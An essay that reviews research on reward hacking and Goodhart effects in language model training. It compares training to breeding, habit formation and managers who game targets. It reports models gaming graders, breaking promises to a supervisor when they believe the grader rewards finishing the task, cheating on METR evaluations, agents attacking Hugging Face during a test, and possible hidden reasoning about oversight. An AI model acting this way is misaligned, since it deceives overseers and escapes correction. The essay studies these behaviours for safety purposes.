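Independent normal noise alone cannot make the target fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in that data, so the reward model also gives high scores to answers that are far too long. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the decline probably happened without gaming. More capable models might not follow the same curves.

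The gold model is a weakness of the experiment because, like the proxies, it is a language model and may miss some of the same flaws, including ones a human judge would notice. If so, the real decline would be steeper than the measured one.

### Later tests of best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n can also reduce quality when the target is a correct answer instead of another model's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose and then fell as n increased. When the researchers penalized answers that were unusual for the reward model, accuracy kept rising. This supports the explanation that reward models fail on such answers.

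An imperfect score does not always cause true quality to decline. Wahi points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. He also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality could rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of training data limits the gain. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and optimised against the proxies using best-of-n and exponential tilting. Exponential tilting multiplies each answer's probability by e^(bs), where s is its proxy score and b sets the strength, and then rescales the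 probabilities to add up to 1.

With both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This fits their theoretical limit. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The limit exists because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If p is 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

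Aouad and colleagues compared two kinds of selection and did not train a policy. Exponential tilting gives the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, but here it only reweighted the same 8,192 answers, which is selection with e^(bs) as the fitness. The close match therefore cannot show what happens when gradient training changes a model and it starts producing new answers.

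In practice, reinforcement learning also depends on what the model happens to try. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning failed to correct agents that pursued a proxy, because they settled on strategies that earned immediate rewards before discovering the safe one. Best-of-n has the same limitation, since it can't choose an answer that the model never writes.

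Gradient training may at least give a warning of reward hacking that best-of-n cannot, because best-of-n does not update the model's parameters. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that trained models on mathematical reasoning. The direction of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions found in a clean run delayed the hacking.

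### Do evolution strategies hack less?

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies, which test slightly different versions of a model, to language models with billions of parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model, each with small random changes to all its parameters.
2. Score the answers that each copy gives.
3. Move the original model's parameters by the average of the random changes, weighted by how far each copy scored above or below the mean.

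Every copy is discarded at the end of the round. But the average of the copies' random changes, weighted by their scores, is the covariance between the scores and the changes, which has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation.

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from one task, in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the shortest correct answer's, so a wrong answer of the right length received the full reward. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question.

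With little or no penalty on KL divergence, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking with evolution strategies, even without a penalty. At similar rewards of about 0.91 and 0.92, the KL divergence averaged 1.59 for GRPO and 0.81 for evolution strategies.

However, each setting had only four runs, and the main results cover two settings for evolution strategies. A method that hacked in 30% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of showing no hacking in eight runs. The reported averages also exclude runs that hacked.

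Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies hack less because they reward a group of slightly different models, so a trick that works only at one exact parameter setting gets little reward. This would not protect against a trick that still works after small parameter changes. They also argue that GRPO is more likely to find a trick because it samples every word at random, while the models in evolution strategies always choose the most likely next word. If so, evolution strategies may have avoided hacking in this task mainly because they tried fewer odd answers. Starting with a model that already uses the trick occasionally would test this.

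A later comparison also casts doubt on how well Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran both methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Two of their models also appear in Qiu and colleagues' results:

| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
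|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO did far better in the second comparison, beating evolution strategies in seven of eight cases across four tasks and two models. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the conflicting results. They didn't test for reward hacking, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim about it.

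They did find another side effect. As evolution strategies continued training the Qwen model on Countdown, its accuracy on an unrelated language test fell by about 10% from its best level, while it stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had also moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), another comparison of the two methods, cites evidence that models forget more as their KL divergence from the starting model grows. The low divergence that Qiu and colleagues found doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they measured it on questions like those in their brevity task, and a model can behave much as before on such questions while changing a great deal on others.

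### Why the target turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why training on a proxy can first raise the target and then lower it. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward increases steadily in one direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's, moving along it raises both. But when training reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the target.

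Suppose a model's answers can have 0 to 1 units of accuracy and 0 to 3 units of flattery. The proxy is accuracy plus flattery, and the target is twice accuracy minus flattery. Training first raises both equally from 0 to 1, where the proxy is 2 and the target is 1. Accuracy is then at its maximum, so further training adds only flattery. When flattery reaches 3, the proxy is 4 and the target is −1. Livestock may show the same pattern once their energy supply reaches its limit.

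Selection can also push a population into such a limit, but it may do harm sooner. If accuracy and flattery vary independently among the model's answers, mild selection on the proxy raises each in proportion to its variance, so it lowers the target from the start if flattery's variance is more than twice accuracy's. The path in the geometric account does not depend on these variances. But policy gradient training learns from sampled answers, so it would also tend to favour whichever quality varies more.

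Karwowski and colleagues tested many proxies in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and calculated policies directly instead of training neural networks. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, but this figure depends on which worlds and proxies they chose.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and target directions is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the flattery example, the gain drops to 71% of the steepest rate when accuracy reaches its limit. This is below the 95% threshold given by the true angle of 72 degrees, so the rule stops training exactly at the target's peak. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending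 on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit for the angle.

### Choosing checkpoints, settings and models

Developers also select models in the literal sense. During training they save versions called checkpoints, and they often keep the one that scores best. Abdi and colleagues, for example, compare the highest validation accuracy that each method reached. A maximum like this is subject to the optimizer's curse. If ten checkpoints would each get 50% of questions right in the long run, the highest score among them on a 200-question test would average about 55%, assuming independent errors. The inflation is usually smaller, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other and answer the same questions.

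The same can happen with prompts, the written instructions given to a model. Wahi describes a production system in which another model judged the explanations. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. A developer who kept the revised prompt for its score could have chosen this trick without knowing it.

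Public leaderboards add another round of selection. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested several variants privately and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points, which on the usual Elo scale would turn an even match into a 57% chance of winning. Private testing also made the ranking unfair, because only a handful of companies knew about it.

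Some of the 50 points may reflect real differences between variants. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 variants averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point lead implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. If half the variance were luck in the voting, the winner would keep about 25 points of its lead in a fresh vote, and if all of it were luck, the lead would disappear. A fresh vote would correct for luck, but not for any difference between what voters like and what is useful.

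As with fund incubation, private testing is gaming if a company makes 20 near-identical variants to get a lucky score. If the company is honestly choosing its next product from 20 serious candidates, it isn't gaming, but luck can inflate the winner's score just as much.

Banning private tests would make the ranking fairer, but the top score could still be too high. If 20 companies each submitted one model, all equally good, and luck gave their scores a standard deviation of 27 points, the top score would average about 50 points above the models' true level.

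## Which institutional process most resembles gradient-based training?

Policy gradient training most resembles the way feedback shapes a worker's habits, because both keep changing the same individual or model toward whatever behavior earned a reward. Selective breeding is a better comparison in two respects, since the animal never learns its score and the breeder, like an AI developer, chooses what to score. Neither comparison involves gaming, but evidence from 2026 suggests that training can also produce models that reason about how a grader will score them and act on that reasoning, much like a manager who games a target.

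### Five candidates

The first of the five candidates is managers who game a target, as the Texarkana contractors did. The next three are laboratories like those in Smaldino and McElreath's model, investment funds chosen by past returns, and selectively bred animals such as hens. The fifth is a worker, such as an interviewer at the employment office Campbell describes, who gets praise after busy days and gradually starts to hurry without deciding to.

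| Process | Does the unit know the measure? | Does it remember past rewards? | One unit or many? | Is variation directed? | Who sets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who games a target | Yes | Yes | One | Yes, by planning | The employer |
| Laboratory favoured by selection | Not necessarily | It makes no difference | Many | No, copying errors go either way | Often nobody in particular |
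| Fund that passes a filter | It makes no difference | It makes no difference | Many | There is little new variation | Investors or the fund company |
| Selectively bred animal | No | No | Many | No | The breeder |
| Worker whose habits follow feedback | Not necessarily | Often, but habits can form without it | One | Partly, since feedback strengthens what came before it | The employer, though the worker's own tastes matter too |
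| Model under policy gradient training | Not necessarily, but it may infer it | No, but they have changed its parameters | One model, many sampled actions | Actions vary at random, but the update is directed | The developer |

In policy gradient training, the score usually isn't part of the model's input, and the model starts each task with no memory of the last. It is a little like a person with amnesia who gets better at a skill without remembering practicing it.

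The table leaves out the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. That stage is more like an apprentice copying a master.

### Reward as selection or as incentive

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, argues that people should think of reward as a means of selection rather than an incentive. He finds it misleading to explain reinforcement learning with the common example of a dog that gets a biscuit when it sits, and so learns to sit for biscuits, because a model never receives anything it could learn to want. In his alternative, a trainer asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit.

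Ringer offers two possibilities in place of the simple argument that models want reward, are sometimes rewarded for fooling people, and will therefore become deceptive. Training may reinforce an act that people approved by mistake, with no aim behind it. Or it may produce a model with a goal that usually goes along with reward, and that model may deceive people to reach its goal. Deliberate deception therefore requires that training first give the model a goal.

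Ringer also applies the idea to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent kept running to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training had favoured both. This explains the agent's behaviour, which is confusing if one assumes that it wanted the coin.

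This explanation is sound, but it doesn't depend on breeding. A dog that always found its biscuit at the right-hand end of a corridor might learn to run right too. If the coin had been somewhere else in one level out of 50, an agent that always ran right would have missed about 2% of its rewards, and training could have started to favour going to the coin. CoinRun is a good reason not to assume that a model pursues whatever earned its reward, but it doesn't help us choose between breeding and habit.

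Ringer describes his essay as a restatement of part of Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), but Turner's account is closer to habit. Turner says that when someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the meal, such as noticing that the shop was nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them at the time. Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

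He gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the AI's habits of finding and moving trash. Even if the AI later learns what the button does, it has no reason to seize it, because no press has strengthened a plan to get the button pressed.

Turner also answers the argument that training must produce models that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who try above all to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection favours reaching red objects as much as earning reward.

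That reply works only while the reward and the things that usually accompany it occur together. If a grader's scores often differ slightly from what the developer wants, a model that considers what the grader will like can score slightly higher than one that simply does the task. Turner limited his claims to a class of policy gradient methods, and said he had not yet analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Most of today's language models learn this way and have already read about rewards, tests and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about graders from the start. Evolution could not strengthen thoughts about reproductive fitness in the same way, because our ancestors had no concept of it.

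### One dog or a hundred

One objection to Ringer's image is that breeding 100 dogs corresponds to a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best performers, rather than to gradient descent. Backpropagation works out how each parameter affected the result, whereas a breeder doesn't need to know why a dog sits. A more accurate version has only one dog. The trainer asks it to sit, records its brain activity, adjusts the connections to make sitting more likely, erases its memory of the session and asks again.

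The difference may not matter much for the average direction of change, since selection on very small random mutations also follows the gradient on average. It matters more for side effects. A dog bred because it sits also passes on genes that have nothing to do with sitting but lie close to genes that do, whereas a plain policy gradient update doesn't move a parameter that had no influence on the sampled actions. However, most parameters in a large network affect many kinds of behaviour, so an update for one task can change behaviour on others, just as selecting for one trait can change another when the same gene influences both.

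Irrelevant behaviour can also spread by coincidence. If a highly rewarded answer happens to open with a greeting, the update makes greetings more likely too. With enough samples the effect mostly averages out, because poorly rewarded answers will open with greetings just as often.

### Breeding or learning

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare gradient descent with natural selection to argue that developers will not get the goals they train for. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. One reply is that training is closer to selective breeding, since developers choose the texts, tasks and rewards. People bred dogs to live with humans, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

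The reply is right about who sets the criterion, but selective breeding has had less reassuring results in farm animals. Breeders got broilers that grew faster but had more leg defects, and dairy cows that gave more milk but were less fertile. Dogs may have turned out better partly because people judged them in the homes and fields where they would live. Dogs also can't work out what a breeder is testing for and fake good behavior until the test is over.

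Learning within a lifetime is closer to gradient training than evolution is, because it repeatedly changes the same individual. A worker tries things and does more of what worked. The worker's brain strengthens particular connections, whereas evolution depends on useful mutations. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on how feedback shapes motives, argues that people are born with very few goals and learn most of them from feedback, so evolution is the wrong comparison for explaining how they acquire goals. The essay also notes that people keep learning while they act, whereas many AI systems stop learning when their training ends.

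Workers differ from models in other ways too. An employer can decide what to pay for but not what a worker enjoys, while a developer can reward anything that a program or a judge can score. A worker may also notice a bad habit forming and resist it, just as someone may avoid an addictive drug because they foresee how it would change them. A model can't refuse an update, but one that understood its training could influence the update by choosing its actions.

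The employment office is therefore the institutional case that best fits gradient-based training, provided that the same interviewers stayed on and drifted into quick interviews without meaning to cheat. As with policy gradient training, this counts as selection only if the units selected are actions, which here are the interviews.

### When a model reasons about its grader

Feedback can strengthen the habit of thinking about the measure, as it does other habits. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis about AI motives because it is a simple goal that leads to high reward without unnecessary reasoning. Related goals could have the same effect. For example, Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes an AI that seeks to have each of its actions reinforced.

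Generality could give such a goal an advantage. Suppose training covers five kinds of task, with 20 rounds on each, and that asking what the grader will check earns 10% more reward on all of them. The model starts out doing this in one attempt out of 1,000. Under the replicator rule, where each behaviour's share grows in proportion to its reward, 20 rounds raise the habit's share to only 0.7%, which is also the most that a trick with the same advantage on only one kind of task would reach. If the habit carries over fully between tasks, its share grows over all 100 rounds and reaches 93%. Real habits may carry over much less.

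*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader prefers. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal this, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever users and grader want the same thing.

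They therefore trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers some coding style f and users who prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If R is the share of programs that then use style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer } f),$$

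where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the two parties opposite preferences was necessary because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations.

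They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, from a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers, changed comparatively little.

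Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, developer wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, developer wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

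At the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewarded task completion roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise. At the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied those odds by about 68. This comes close to directly applying the fixed-behaviour test, which is whether a measure would still fail if no unit knew what it was. The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about the measure, so a habit that didn't depend on that knowledge can't fully explain it.

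The result has limits. Safety training may have changed how the released o3 behaves. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise in reward-seeking was small or uncertain. The documents also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises in both conditions, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. Asking the model may not help because, according to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, almost any question on the subject led to long reasoning about what the questioner really wanted, and that reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

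*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that written reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight also increased during the same stretch of o3's training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In one environment it increased while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't explain the rise there. Observed reward hacking in training remained very rare, so a model may start reasoning about its grader well before it cheats often.

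People still disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. In the discussion around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Anthropic's Opus seems to obey an overpowering urge rather than pursue a goal such as satisfying the user. That would make it more like the worker than the manager. Another replies by citing the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, but those results come from o3 and can't settle the question for Opus.

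### Cheating in 2026

Newer models have cheated in ways that affect how well researchers can measure them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed as cheating.

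METR tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

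A high cheating rate alone does not show that a model reasons about its scorer. Shortcuts can spread through training without intent, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. But METR did observe substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment.

The motive is clearer in an incident from July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. This is comparable to a manager studying the rules of a bonus scheme, and it has no counterpart in a bred hen.

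The investigators inferred this motive from the agents' messages and written reasoning, and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The incident also happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training gave the agents a lasting desire for reward. The agents may have treated passing the test as their assigned task.

### Which remedy fits which comparison

Each comparison supports a different inference about training and suggests a different remedy.

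| If training resembles | One can infer | The remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A fund passing a filter | The winning score is partly luck | Score the chosen model again on new questions |
| A laboratory favoured by selection | A shortcut can spread without anyone intending it | Change what earns reward, since a rule against cheating won't catch an honest shortcut |
| A selectively bred animal | Traits that nobody scores may get worse | Score more traits and compare each version with earlier ones |
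| A worker whose habits follow feedback | The model may learn anything that accompanied reward | Vary the tasks until the intended behaviour and its accompaniments separate |
| A manager who games a target | Good behaviour may depend on what the model expects a grader to reward | Change the model's beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes |

Remedies that work on habits may not work on reward-seeking. In CoinRun, moving the coin during training would probably have helped. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts its grader can earn as much reward as one with the intended aim, however varied the tasks are. When it does, training does not favour the second model.

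Penalising cheating could even make matters worse. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, 9% in a way that monitors catch and 1% in a way they miss. Penalties could eliminate the detected cheating and leave the undetected 1%. If the model can also learn what the monitors detect, it may switch to the kind of cheating they miss.

In a test where o3 could falsify records, OpenAI saw misaligned actions fall from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model, and reasoning about grading or oversight fall from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. Similarly, METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

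Another approach, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so taking it doesn't go against the developer's instructions. Højmark and colleagues say this can partly reduce the harm but still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

The choice of remedy therefore depends on why a model behaves as it does, which its behaviour in training may not reveal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting AI motives, warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Developers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues before deciding what to penalise. If changing a model's beliefs about the grader does not change its behaviour, correcting the rewards may be enough. Developers would need to repeat the test in each setting, because a model may reason about graders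 when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.
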